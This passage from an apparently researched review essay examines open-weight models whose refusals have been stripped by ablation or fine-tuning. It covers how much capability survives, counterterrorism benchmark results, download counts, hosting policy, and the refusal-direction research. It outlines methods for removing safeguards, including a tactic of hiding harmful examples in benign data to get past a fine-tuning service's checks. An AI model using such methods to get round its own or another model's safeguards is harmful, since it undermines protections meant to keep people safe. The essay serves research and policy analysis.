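| Judging whether code is vulnerable | 58.4% | 57.2% | 55.7% | 56.8% |
| Naming the type of weakness | 19.3% | 18.5% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| Finding a vulnerable line (first guess) | 9.0% | 10.1% | 4.1% | 7.0% |
| Finding the root cause (first guess) | 29.4% | 28.3% | – | – |
| Writing a Java repair that passes all tests | 1.1% | 3.4% | – | – |

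Most of the differences between the original and ablated models are small, and neither version is consistently better. Refusals can't explain much on the first two tasks, because both versions of Gemma gave a usable answer about 97 percent of the time. The ablated Qwen gave fewer usable answers than the original, 92 percent against 97 when judging whether code was vulnerable. Finding the vulnerable line is the only task on which both ablated models did better, but even the best of the four models got its first guess right only about one time in ten.

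The gap between the ablated copy of Gemma and the original was largest for repairs. Li and colleagues asked both to fix 59 known flaws in Java programs, using each of the three wordings, for 177 requests per model. The ablated copy wrote a usable patch 120 times and the original 53 times. Most of these patches failed. Of the ablated copy's patches, 58 compiled, 12 blocked the known attack and 6 passed every test, compared with 16, 3 and 2 of the original's.

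The ablated copy produced three times as many finished repairs, mainly because it attempted more. About 5 percent of its usable patches passed every test, compared with about 4 percent of the original's, but there were too few successes for that difference to be meaningful.

The original model's difficulty came largely from how requests were worded. It wrote 32 usable patches when asked in plain code-review language, 13 when the request mentioned permission and 8 when it used security terms. The ablated copy wrote 40 with the plain wording and 80 across the other two. When Li and colleagues used only the plain wording and also included flaws in Python and C/C++ programs, the original did better in all three sets, with 15 successful repairs out of 195 against 10 for the ablated copy. These totals combine slightly different final tests, and a few patches either way would change the result.

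Defenders who can phrase requests in plain language therefore seem to lose nothing by keeping the original model, but those whose tools automatically fill every prompt with security terms might do better with the ablated copy. Li and colleagues caution that they tested finished public copies, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of removing refusals. They don't recommend removing safeguards, and want developers to measure whether safeguarded models still give defenders correct and usable help.

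Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, tried to remove only the refusals about cybersecurity from 24 open models made by 10 developers. All three work for the security company Cracken AI, and they write that they need the best possible model for authorised offensive operations, which an automated agent can carry out with less supervision if it doesn't refuse. If this selective removal worked reliably, defenders could have such a model without anyone publishing one that also helps with biological weapons.

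It worked best on Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. On the company's own prompts, refusals of harmful cybersecurity requests fell from 100 to 7 percent, but the model still refused all requests for explicit content and between 44 and 88 percent of requests in four other areas. The effect was weaker on prompts from established benchmarks, where refusals fell from 88 to 51 percent for cybercrime and from 100 to 88 percent for chemical and biological topics.

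Most of the other models could not be edited so selectively. Averaged over all 24, refusals fell by 15.5 percentage points for cybercrime, the intended target, but by 22.3 points for misinformation and 13.3 points for chemical and biological requests. Some models barely changed. Hadetskyi and colleagues note that other tools can remove refusals from at least some of these models, but only by removing them on all topics.

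The study counted refusals by searching for stock phrases and did not check whether the security answers were correct. The edited models also complied less as requests became less similar to the examples used to make the edit. The study is good evidence that refusals in different areas can be partly separated, but its support for the claim that defenders need such models is mainly the company's own assertion.

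### The critics' case

The most direct evidence against uncensored variants comes from the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism built to test what models will do for someone planning an attack. In a July 2026 pilot, it graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each request was a single message with no jailbreak attempt. The models refused outright 57 percent of the time, and about a third of the answers gave help beyond what a web search would have returned. Two of the models had been deliberately stripped of refusals, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests.

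A full run followed in October, with more than 200 requests sent to each of 134 models. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, which draws on an article in WIRED, reports that only two passed completely. Another 81 failed, meaning they either answered at least one mass-casualty request in full or scored below 90 out of 100. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, while an ablated copy of it scored 3.

That pair is the clearest measure of the refusals' effect. It is weaker evidence about danger, because Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024 and may have been little help to an attacker even when it complied. In the pilot, the benchmark's designers tried to address this by running equivalent web searches and grading what the models added.

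Tech Against Terrorism framed each request in three ways, with an open terrorist aim, as a clandestine operation, and as a question from a safety researcher. Claiming to be a researcher, with no proof, made an answer almost nine times as likely, though the models still answered only 16.9 percent of those attempts. In the cyber defence competition, by contrast, students' truthful statements that they had permission seem to have raised refusals. The two results don't conflict, because the models and requests differed, but together they suggest that models are bad at using what people say about themselves. Hartford's side therefore has a fair complaint about how refusals work now, although the gap between 97 and 3 shows that refusals still have some value.

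Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, finds it odd that people debate superintelligence but hardly discuss the models without refusals that anyone can already download. He values open weights for privacy, cost and national independence, but wants developers to try removing their own models' refusals before release and publish the results. If the refusals are easy to remove and the model is highly capable, he thinks a controlled release, or no release, may be the right response.

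Hadley also thinks that small nudges can add up for somebody who is radicalising alone. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, has a similar concern. He told NPR that some ablated models respond to violent plans with enthusiasm, which could push an isolated person further. Weidmann compares the models with a search engine, but a search engine doesn't respond to a user's plans with encouragement. Hunter accepts that such models have legitimate uses, such as helping police simulate possible attacks.

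Evidence of actual harm is more limited. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 attacks or plots in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. But those cases involve at least 11 tools, and the totals don't separate stripped models from ordinary chatbots. Reports about stripped models are mostly anecdotes. ENTER.CO describes a neo-Nazi who used one to train an extremist chatbot and sold access to it. NPR cites research by the AI security company Alice that found a cybercrime forum member recommending Weidmann's program to someone who wanted help with scam calls.

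### Counting models and downloads

Uncensored models have quickly become common. NPR counted more than 6,000 ablated models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing open models, up from about 600 in 2024. NCITE found that ablated models outnumber those whose refusals were removed in other ways. A slightly wider count in July 2026 included more than 6,500 models tagged as ablated, uncensored or something similar, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

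Ablated versions of new models also appear online sooner than they used to. Tech Against Terrorism found that they took more than 24 days on average in 2024 and now take less than three. Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

He also gives the largest figures. In the Financial Times report, which The Irish Times ran as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, he says that people have used his program to make more than 3,500 variants since its release in 2025, and that users have downloaded these 13 million times. He is describing his own tool, and the report includes no independent check of his figures. Many of the 3,500 may also be among the models that NPR counted, so the two numbers can't be added together.

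None of these figures measures misuse. Model counts include many near-copies, since people often publish the same variant in several sizes or file formats. Download counts include repeat downloads, automated downloads, and downloads by curious users who may delete the model after an evening. They also include downloads for research, such as Li and colleagues' experiments, which depended on public ablated models. But download counts can also understate misuse, because one person can pass a copy to others or run it as a service for thousands of customers.

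NPR points out that these models run on the user's own computer without an internet connection, so the developer usually can't see what anyone asks. That privacy attracts honest users as well as criminals. Even a complete log of harmful requests would not be enough to measure the harm from misuse, which also depends on what those users could have done without the model. If the figure of 13 million downloads is right, it shows that anyone with a reasonably good computer can now get and run these models.

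### Hosts and lawmakers

Hugging Face's rules restrict some of what these models can produce. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party record from August 2026, anyone who uploads a model must take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that people use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. A version that ConductAtlas recorded in May also prohibits content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. An ablated general-purpose model could generate all of this material and code, but its uploader can reply that it wasn't made for that purpose.

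Hugging Face has done little to restrict uncensored models. Stokel-Walker reported on 11 November 2026 that it had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and that thousands of other uncensored models remained. A rule based on how uploaders describe their models is easy to apply, but uploaders can evade it by giving the same file a blander description. A ban on all ablated models would be harder to evade by relabelling, but it would also remove the copies that researchers and some defenders use. Weidmann is already working to keep his program available if platforms start removing such models.

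GitHub, which hosts the program, told the Financial Times that it prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks. It said it allows code that could be used to develop malware because such code has educational value and benefits the security community. Google called refusal ablation "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its models before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it doesn't release models it considers a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations.

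NCITE demonstrated ablated models to members of the US House of Representatives in late April 2026. Such software was on mainstream public sites, but one of the members, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that it was readily available on "kind of the black market". The Trump administration later introduced a framework under which the largest developers voluntarily submit new models for a government safety check before release. Gizmodo reports that the framework exempts all open-source models, and that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards.

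## How much usefulness survives when refusals are removed

The thousands of uncensored variants online are valuable to defenders, or to criminals, only if they still work well. In the rough formula for misuse cost, this is *s*, the share of the usefulness gained in alignment training that survives the removal of refusals. Calculating it takes three scores on the same test:

$$s = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{stripped}} - \text{score}_{\text{base}}}{\text{score}_{\text{original}} - \text{score}_{\text{base}}}$$

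Researchers usually test only the original assistant and the stripped copy, not the base model. They can still infer that *s* is about 1 if the stripped copy matches the original and alignment training had improved the score. But on a knowledge test where base models already do about as well as assistants, an unchanged score gives almost no information about *s*.

### The first results, from 2023

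Three teams reported in late 2023 that a little fine-tuning removes most of a chat model's refusals, but some checked more closely than others whether the altered models were still useful.

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned open-weight models that Meta had given extensive safety training. For less than $200, they produced a version of the 70-billion-parameter model that refused 5 of 520 harmful requests. On a second set of 783 requests, refusals fell from 744 to 5. A person read every answer to the second set to find refusals the software had missed, but did not grade the quality of the answers.

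The evidence of retained usefulness comes from two multiple-choice tests. The 70-billion-parameter model's score rose from 62 to 63 percent on MMLU, and from 82 to 83 percent on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. A model can do well on both without writing a sentence, so the scores don't show whether it could still understand a vague request and carry it through.

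In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations and tested them on 200 harmful questions about topics that the fine-tuning had not covered. The models each answered between 0 and 25.5 percent of these questions before fine-tuning and at least 98 percent afterwards.

Yang and colleagues measured usefulness with six benchmarks covering knowledge, arithmetic, reasoning, languages, reading and common sense. Each model's average changed by less than three points, and some averages rose. Individual scores changed more. The 7-billion-parameter Baichuan 2 gained about eight points on reasoning and lost about six on common sense, though its average fell by less than one. Yang and colleagues suggest that safety training may have been limiting some abilities, which could explain the gains, but changes in both directions could also be noise.

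They also gave the original and altered models 780 ordinary prompts, and had GPT-4 and a reward model grade the answers. Neither set of grades showed an obvious difference between the models. On one of the four prompt sets, GPT-4's preferences matched a human annotator's 95 percent of the time. This test comes closest of all the 2023 evidence to measuring helpfulness, because the models had to write real answers to the kinds of requests people make.

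Yang and colleagues altered assistants rather than base models because base models are poor at conversation and at following instructions, so assistants "can be misused more readily". This is also the first premise of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument. But Yang and colleagues gave it only as a reason for their design, and they did not compare the altered assistants with base models.

The third team, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, altered the small Llama 2-Chat model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. They had GPT-4 rate the models' answers to 330 harmful requests. After fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples, the share of answers that got the worst possible rating rose from 1.8 to 91.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 80 percent for Llama. These ratings measure harm, not how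 useful the altered models remained for ordinary requests.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama on popular collections of harmless instructions, as an ordinary customer might, and refusals still weakened. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of fully harmful answers rose from about 5 percent to 32 percent with one collection and to 24 percent with another. For Llama, it rose from less than 1 percent to between 12 and 19 percent. They suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with keeping it harmless.

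People who only want a more useful model can therefore remove some of its refusals by accident. The effect was much smaller than with harmful examples, though, and most harmful requests still did not get a fully harmful answer.

Qi and colleagues' results also show why a low refusal rate is weak evidence of usefulness. After one of the harmless fine-tuning runs, about 45 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to harmful requests contained no stock refusal phrase, but the judge gave only 32 percent the worst rating. In one case where the two measures disagreed, a model asked for an article linking vaccines to autism didn't refuse, but the article it wrote concluded that there was no link.

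### Two methods on the same six models

Because the 2023 studies relied on fine-tuning and used different models and tests, they can't show whether some ways of removing refusals do more damage than others. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compared two methods on the same six models. Three are chat models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and three are reasoning models of the same sizes, which write out their working before they answer.

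Halloran removed refusals either by fine-tuning models on a large amount of harmless text with a few harmful examples mixed in, or by refusal ablation, which involves no training. Halloran then ran seven tests of science knowledge, common sense, general knowledge and instruction-following. The fine-tuned models lost an average of 13.4 percent of their original scores, and the ablated ones lost 2.2 percent. These are relative losses, so a fall from 80 to 72 counts as 10 percent.

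The table gives refusal rates on StrongREJECT and scores on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, both in percent.

| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals, fine-tuned | Refusals, ablated | IFEval, original | IFEval, fine-tuned | IFEval, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4 | 24.6 | 38.7 | 86.8 | 54.7 | 86.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 24.9 | 9.9 | 79.9 | 30.9 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5 | 50.8 | 22.4 | 54.6 | 27.6 | 53.6 |
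| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 81.2 | 34.8 | 70.6 | 38.0 | 37.4 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 45.4 | 21.7 | 26.2 | 64.3 | 35.9 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning | 39.3 | 28.8 | 26.5 | 73.5 | 31.9 | 76.5 |

The contrast between fine-tuning and ablation is clearest in Llama-3.1-8B, which originally refused 98.4 percent of harmful requests. Fine-tuning cut refusals to 24.9 percent but also lowered the model's IFEval score from 79.9 to 30.9. Ablating the original instead cut refusals to 9.9 percent and left the IFEval score at 80.3. Across all seven tests, the fine-tuned copy scored 20 percent lower than the original, while the ablated copy showed no measurable loss.

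The drop in instruction-following accounted for more than two-fifths of the fine-tuned copy's total loss. On the other six tests, the copy lost about 13 percent on average. MMLU alone would have shown a fall from 68.3 to 58.1, but not the much larger damage to instruction-following, which is mainly what alignment training adds.

From these scores, *s* on instruction-following is about 1 for the ablated Llama, whatever the base model would have scored. For the fine-tuned copy, *s* depends on the base model's score. If that score were 20, an invented figure, *s* would be (30.9 − 20) / (79.9 − 20), or about 0.18. In that case, removing Llama's refusals by fine-tuning would have lost most of the assistant's improvement over its base model in instruction-following.

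Halloran also tested whether the models would help with cyberattacks, using 1,000 requests based on known attack techniques. A judge model decided whether each answer would help. For the smallest chat model, the share of requests it helped with rose from 67.7 percent to about 98 percent with either method. The original Llama-3.1-8B refused 98.4 percent of the StrongREJECT requests but already helped with 98.1 percent of the cyberattack requests, so removing its refusals could hardly raise that figure. The two tests differ in topic and wording, and how much of a model's usefulness its refusals withhold seems to depend heavily on the requests tested.

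### The training data or the missing refusals

Halloran's fine-tuned models probably became less useful at least partly because of the kind of text they were trained on. Ordinary book text for the model to complete made up 98 percent of the fine-tuning data. Training a chat model on such text for long enough pushes it back towards continuing text, as base models do. It would probably follow instructions less well even if none of the data had been harmful and all its refusals had survived. Halloran's results therefore don't establish that fine-tuning destroys usefulness and ablation doesn't. Halloran comes close to this conclusion, describing the fine-tuned models as "poorly suited as adversarial tools".

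Three pieces of evidence suggest that much of the damage came from the fine-tuning data. Ablation removed more refusals from Llama-3.1-8B than fine-tuning did but didn't impair its instruction-following, so losing refusals doesn't by itself damage a model. Lermen and colleagues had fine-tuned a much larger model without lowering its benchmark scores, and Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned eight models whose answers to ordinary prompts were about as good afterwards. Neither team mixed book text in with its harmful examples.

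Still, the studies are hard to compare because the earlier models were older and the teams trained them differently. Halloran didn't include a control model fine-tuned on the book text alone, which would have separated the two explanations. The 13.4 percent is therefore best read as the loss from one recipe. Halloran was interested in that recipe because other researchers had used a similar one to get harmful examples past the checks on a closed model's fine-tuning service, by hiding them among mostly harmless data. People who have a model's weights don't need to hide harmful examples, so they can avoid this loss.

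In a final experiment, Halloran fine-tuned the ablated models again on a large collection of ordinary instructions. Refusals partly came back, with no large drop in general helpfulness. This is surprising given Qi and colleagues' finding that ordinary instructions weaken refusals. Hartford found that open assistants trained on ChatGPT's answers pick up its refusals, which suggests one explanation, though Halloran did not test it. An instruction collection that contains some refusals could restore them in a model that rarely refuses, but might dilute them in a model that often does.

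### Weaker results on reasoning models

Ablation worked less well on the reasoning models. It cut their refusals by an average of 29 percent, compared with 74 percent for the ordinary chat models. It also lowered their scores more, by about 4 percent on average, compared with about 0.3 percent for the chat models. The 2.2 percent loss that Halloran reports for ablation is the average of these two losses.

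Ablation worked worst on the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model still refused 70.6 percent of harmful requests, down from 81.2 percent, and its scores fell by 5.4 percent.

The three reasoning models' instruction-following scores on IFEval held steady or rose, but two of the models did worse on other tests. Their scores on easy science questions fell by almost nine points, from 78.8 to 69.9 and from 78.1 to 69.2, and their MMLU scores fell by about four points. Testing only instruction-following would have missed these losses.

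I would not read much into the exact size of these losses.

Halloran scored the multiple-choice tests without the chat format these models normally use, because that format lowered every model's score. Halloran also used an ablation procedure that other researchers had developed on models without written reasoning, and changed it very little. A procedure designed for reasoning models might remove more refusals and harm the models less.

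### The spread behind the averages

Halloran used one version of ablation, but several are in use. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tested whether four publicly available tools would run on 16 chat models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Young measured refusals after ablation on only eight models, using one tool, and compared benchmark scores before and after ablation on only three models, using three tools.

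Scores for general knowledge and common sense fell by less than one percentage point on average for every tool. Arithmetic scores changed more. The table shows the change, in percentage points, on a test of multi-step grade-school maths problems.

| Model | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |
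| Average | −7.81 | −0.13 | −0.28 |

Most of these changes are too small to interpret, since each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Yi-1.5-9B's fall of 18.81 points, from 70.9 to 52.1 percent, is far too large to be noise of that kind, and it accounts for most of tool A's poor average. The same model produced the best result in the table with a different tool.

Young suggests that the parts of a model that handle refusal may overlap with those that handle mathematical reasoning. If so, the overlap must be avoidable, because two of the tools left Yi's arithmetic almost intact. A careless edit can seriously damage a model that a better edit may barely harm. Because people share altered models and can pick a good copy, the best available copy is a better guide to the risk of misuse than the average one. But someone who downloads a copy without testing it may well get a bad one.

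Young also measured how far ablation changed the models' behaviour on harmless requests. For each request, the original gives every possible first token (a word or part of a word) a probability *P*, and the ablated copy gives it a probability *Q*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence sums up the difference:

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities. If the original started its replies with each of two words half the time, and the copy used one 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, the divergence would be about 0.5. Across the eight models, Young's averages ranged from 0.04 to 1.65.

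The models that changed most on harmless requests also tended to keep the most refusals. The two most altered models still refused 42 and 54 percent of harmful requests, while the two least altered refused 16 and 24 percent. The correlation across all eight models was 0.87, the opposite of what a trade-off between removing refusals and preserving other behavior would produce. Some models seem to lose their refusals with little other damage, while others keep more of them and are damaged in the process, as Halloran's smallest reasoning model was. These results are weak evidence for a general rule because they cover only eight models and one tool, and Young ran each experiment only once.

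### Truthfulness

Truthfulness, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a misuser needs, is where small losses turn up most consistently.

The usual test is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Yang and colleagues found that scores fell as they used more harmful examples to fine-tune a model. In Halloran's study, all six models gave more wrong answers after either fine-tuning or ablation. The share of wrong answers rose by an average of 8.9 percentage points after fine-tuning and 3.6 after ablation. For Llama-3.1-8B, ablation raised the share from 53.8 to 56.6 percent.

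Halloran also gave the models a task much closer to ordinary work, summarising long transcripts of city council meetings, and had another model check the summaries for factual errors. Fine-tuning raised the share of summaries with an error by an average of 41 percentage points, and from 54.7 to 96.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Ablation lowered the average share by 1.7 points, and Llama's share fell to 43.3 percent.

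So ablated models became a little more likely to choose popular falsehoods, but no more likely to misreport a document they were given. Alignment training may make a model less likely to accept dubious claims, and this tendency may overlap with refusal. The drop on TruthfulQA is small, so it might instead come from slight general damage to the model. In either case, a misuser would get a few more errors when the model answers from memory, and these are the errors a beginner is least able to catch.

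### Changes on a task with nothing to refuse

Benchmarks with right answers can miss changes in how a model weighs evidence. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes using a task that models don't refuse. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read the same briefings and debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall. Fafuła used 60 companies over 18 weeks and asked for each prediction five times.

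Fafuła tested two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, each alongside an ablated copy from the same publisher. Together they made 21,600 decisions, half of them by the original models, which never refused. Weekly share price movements are close to random, so no model could do well through skill, and none did. Fafuła wanted to see which way the models leaned when the evidence was inconclusive.

The ablated copies predicted a rise in Polish shares more often than the originals did, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95 percent confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 for Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). Fafuła had registered this hypothesis before collecting the data. The gap appeared in weeks when the market fell as well as when it rose, so it wasn't simply due to a good year for the market.

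Each model also had to write a sentence criticizing its own decision. The ablated copies wrote longer sentences and used words expressing doubt less often, with the rate falling from 3.5 to 1.3 per hundred words for Qwen and from 3.7 to 2.7 for Gemma. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 for Qwen and fell by 0.008 for Gemma.

Ordinary tests of instruction-following would have missed nearly all of this. Every model gave every answer in the required format. The two versions of Qwen did equally well on Fafuła's other checks, but the ablated Gemma did slightly worse than the original. In 85 percent of cases it named a specific event or price that would change its answer, down from 95 percent.

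Fafuła argues that this is collateral damage, because if the models were just speaking more freely, confidence should have risen in both. Gemma's tiny fall in confidence weakens this argument. It also isn't clear that removing refusals in particular causes the optimism, because the study didn't test whether another edit of similar size would have the same effect. Fafuła acknowledges that the results come from one task in Polish and one publisher's ablated copies, and that the shift might be a general positivity unrelated to finance.

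Even so, it is the best evidence that a model can pass the usual checks even though its advice has changed. An investor, or anyone else who relies on a model's judgement, could lose money by using a copy that is more optimistic and mentions fewer doubts. Such a copy could also mislead a misuser who asks whether a plan will work.

Small differences between public copies of original and ablated models, good or bad, may come from how the copies were packaged. In Fafuła's pilot, ablation seemed to make a model state more confidence, but the two versions had been compressed with different software. In a properly matched Gemma pair, stated confidence fell after ablation. Later, an outdated file that came with the ablated Gemma garbled its instructions, and Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it. Li and colleagues, whose security tests found little difference between original and ablated models,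 also used public copies.

### Jailbreaks and broad misalignment

Two other lines of research sound as if they measure the cost of removing refusals, but they are about different things.

The "jailbreak tax" is a name from 2025 for the loss of accuracy in answers that people get by bypassing a model's refusals, mostly with a prompt. A jailbreak prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so any loss ends when the user stops using the prompt. The loss may come from the prompt itself, which can be long or strange. The jailbreak tax therefore can't be used to estimate how much accuracy a model loses through fine-tuning or ablation.

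Altering a model's weights can also remove more refusals than a jailbreak prompt does. Lermen and colleagues tried a simple jailbreak on the original Llama 2-Chat models, which still refused between 35 and 55 percent of harmful requests. With the same prompt, their altered 7- and 70-billion-parameter models refused none. If jailbroken answers are worse than normal ones, a misuser has a reason to prefer an altered model, but this isn't evidence that the altered model is equally impaired.

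The second line of research concerns emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and Fafuła calls the optimism of ablated models its "behavioral cousin". The comparison is reasonable up to a point, since a narrow change has wide effects in both cases. But a model that has learned to comply does what its user asks, including things it should have refused, while a broadly misaligned model may behave badly towards people who asked for nothing harmful, and its user can't rely on it.

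The distinction affects how much harm misuse could do. A compliant model stays useful to whoever runs it, but a broadly misaligned one might mislead a criminal as readily as anyone else, so it would keep less of its usefulness. Testers can't tell the two apart by refusal rates, so they would have to ask harmless questions and check whether the answers are hostile or deceptive.

The fine-tuned models' extra wrong answers on TruthfulQA could reflect dishonesty or simply damage, and Halloran and Fafuła did not test which. Damage seems more likely, because the models also failed to follow harmless formatting instructions. Halloran points out that Betley and colleagues also used TruthfulQA to test models fine-tuned to comply, but did not test the original models for comparison, so their scores couldn't show whether fine-tuning had made the models less truthful.

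### Short answers and long tasks

In ordinary chat models, knowledge, common sense and the ability to follow simple instructions survive ablation well. Instruction-following matters more than the other two because alignment training adds so much of it. The evidence that it survives comes mainly from Halloran's six models and a test that checks only the form of an answer, with some support from the meeting summaries. For fine-tuning, the best evidence that ordinary answers stay about as good is still Yang and colleagues' 780 graded prompts, which tested models that are now three years old.

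Almost all of these tests end after one reply. Yang and colleagues held conversations of up to four turns with an altered model and found that it mostly stayed harmful, but they didn't test whether it stayed useful. Young notes that nobody knows how ablated models perform over long conversations or thousands of interactions.

Halloran's study includes one multi-step task, in which each model tried to persuade another model to answer harmful requests, with up to 20 attempts at each. The ablated models succeeded more often than the originals in all 12 match-ups, while the fine-tuned ones did worse than the originals in half of them. This suggests that ablated models can still persist at a task. But some of the improvement may have come from greater willingness, and writing a series of persuasive messages is much simpler than running an operation with many different steps.

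Small losses could matter most in agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps with little supervision. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake will finish a 50-step task about 61 percent of the time. If removing its refusals lowers the rate to 98 percent per step, it will finish about 36 percent of the time. A one-point difference would be too small to detect in most of the studies above. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the true effect could be much smaller.

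Removing refusals could also make some agents more reliable, because an agent that refuses halfway through a task fails it, however capable it is. The models in Halloran's and Young's comparisons had at most about 15 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to the much larger open models people would choose for difficult work.

Researchers could test this using only harmless tasks. They could give a large open model and its ablated copy the same long job, such as repairing a big program, and count how often each one finishes.

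## Why refusals can be removed without the rest

A chat model learns to follow instructions and to refuse in the same late stage of training, and both behaviors depend on the same weights, so it isn't obvious why ablation should leave instruction-following intact. Researchers have looked for an explanation in the model's internal activity while it processes a request, in the opening words of its replies, and in how little fine-tuning changes a pretrained network.

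### What a direction is

A language model turns each token in a prompt into a list of numbers, which each layer of the network adjusts in turn. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the list has 5,120 numbers. A direction is a pattern across the whole list. Many concepts, such as the sentiment of a passage, roughly correspond to a direction. The more closely the list matches the pattern, the more strongly the concept is present.

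Suppose a model's internal state consists of three numbers. The first represents whether the model will refuse, the second whether the request contains a doubtful claim, and the third whether the user wants a short answer. A harmful request might produce (5, 2, 7). Setting the first number to zero gives (0, 2, 7), which removes the signal to refuse while the later layers still receive the information about the claim and the length.

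This works because each concept has a number to itself. Geometrically, the three directions are at right angles. Now suppose the later layers decide how sceptical to be by combining the first two numbers:

$$\text{scepticism} = 0.6 \times \text{refusal} + 0.8 \times \text{doubtful claim}$$

Scepticism starts at 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2, or 4.6. Removing the refusal direction lowers it to 1.6, a drop of about two-thirds, because the directions for refusal and scepticism overlap.

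Overlap does much less damage on harmless requests, because they produce hardly any refusal signal to remove. If a harmless request produces (0.2, 2, 7), scepticism falls only from 1.72 to 1.6. An edit could therefore leave ordinary work almost unchanged even if refusal overlaps with something useful.

Real models also have more dimensions, so their directions can overlap less. Two random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space typically overlap by about 0.014 (one divided by the square root of 5,120), on a scale where 1 means they are identical. But the directions a model learns in training aren't random, and those for related concepts may overlap much more.

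### A single direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models and found in each one a single direction that controlled refusal. The models had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, whose developers had used different kinds of alignment training.

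The original models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Suppressing the direction sharply reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers, while strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three ways yoga benefits physical health, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. If the direction merely accompanied refusal without causing it, one of these effects might have appeared by chance, but both would be unlikely to appear in 13 models.

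Most other abilities barely changed. Scores for general knowledge, science and arithmetic stayed within the margin of error in all but two of the models, but TruthfulQA scores consistently fell. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA's questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to what models refuse to discuss. If refusal and scepticism overlap, we would expect this drop from the toy example.

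The refusal direction also helps explain a kind of jailbreak in which a string of apparent nonsense, added to a harmful request, stops a model from refusing. In the smallest Qwen model, one such string reduced activity along the direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length did not. The researchers examined only one string and one model.

Results for Llama 2 fit the account less well. On a test of 159 harmful requests, the ablated 70-billion-parameter model complied with 62.9 percent, but with only 4.4 percent when given its default instructions, which include safety guidelines. If refusal depended entirely on one direction, those instructions should have made little difference once the direction was removed. Default instructions changed the Qwen models' results by less than ten percentage points. The researchers suspect that the two model families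 respond differently to such instructions in general, since the wording didn't seem to explain the gap.

Arditi and colleagues call their study an existence proof. They warn that the finding may not hold for larger models, and that the direction they named "refusal" could represent something else, such as harm or danger.

### Several directions, and a separate one for harm

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models for other directions that control refusal. They found families of directions that form cones, meaning that any mixture of a few basic directions, in positive amounts, also controls refusal. Every model they tested had cones with up to five basic directions, though the mixtures became less reliable as the number rose. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones.

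The directions in a cone might all be versions of one mechanism, so Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether they work independently. When they suppressed one refusal direction, a second one at right angles to it also weakened in later layers, so being at right angles doesn't guarantee independence. The toy example leaves out this effect. Setting the first number to zero doesn't immediately change the second, but later layers compute new numbers from all three.

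Under a stricter test, two directions are independent only if suppressing either one leaves the other equally strong in every layer. Several directions passed this test. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model, suppressing more of them removed more refusals, and suppressing four together removed more than suppressing the direction found by the earlier method. So a model can have several mechanisms for refusing, and the direction that Arditi and colleagues found may be effective because it affects more than one.

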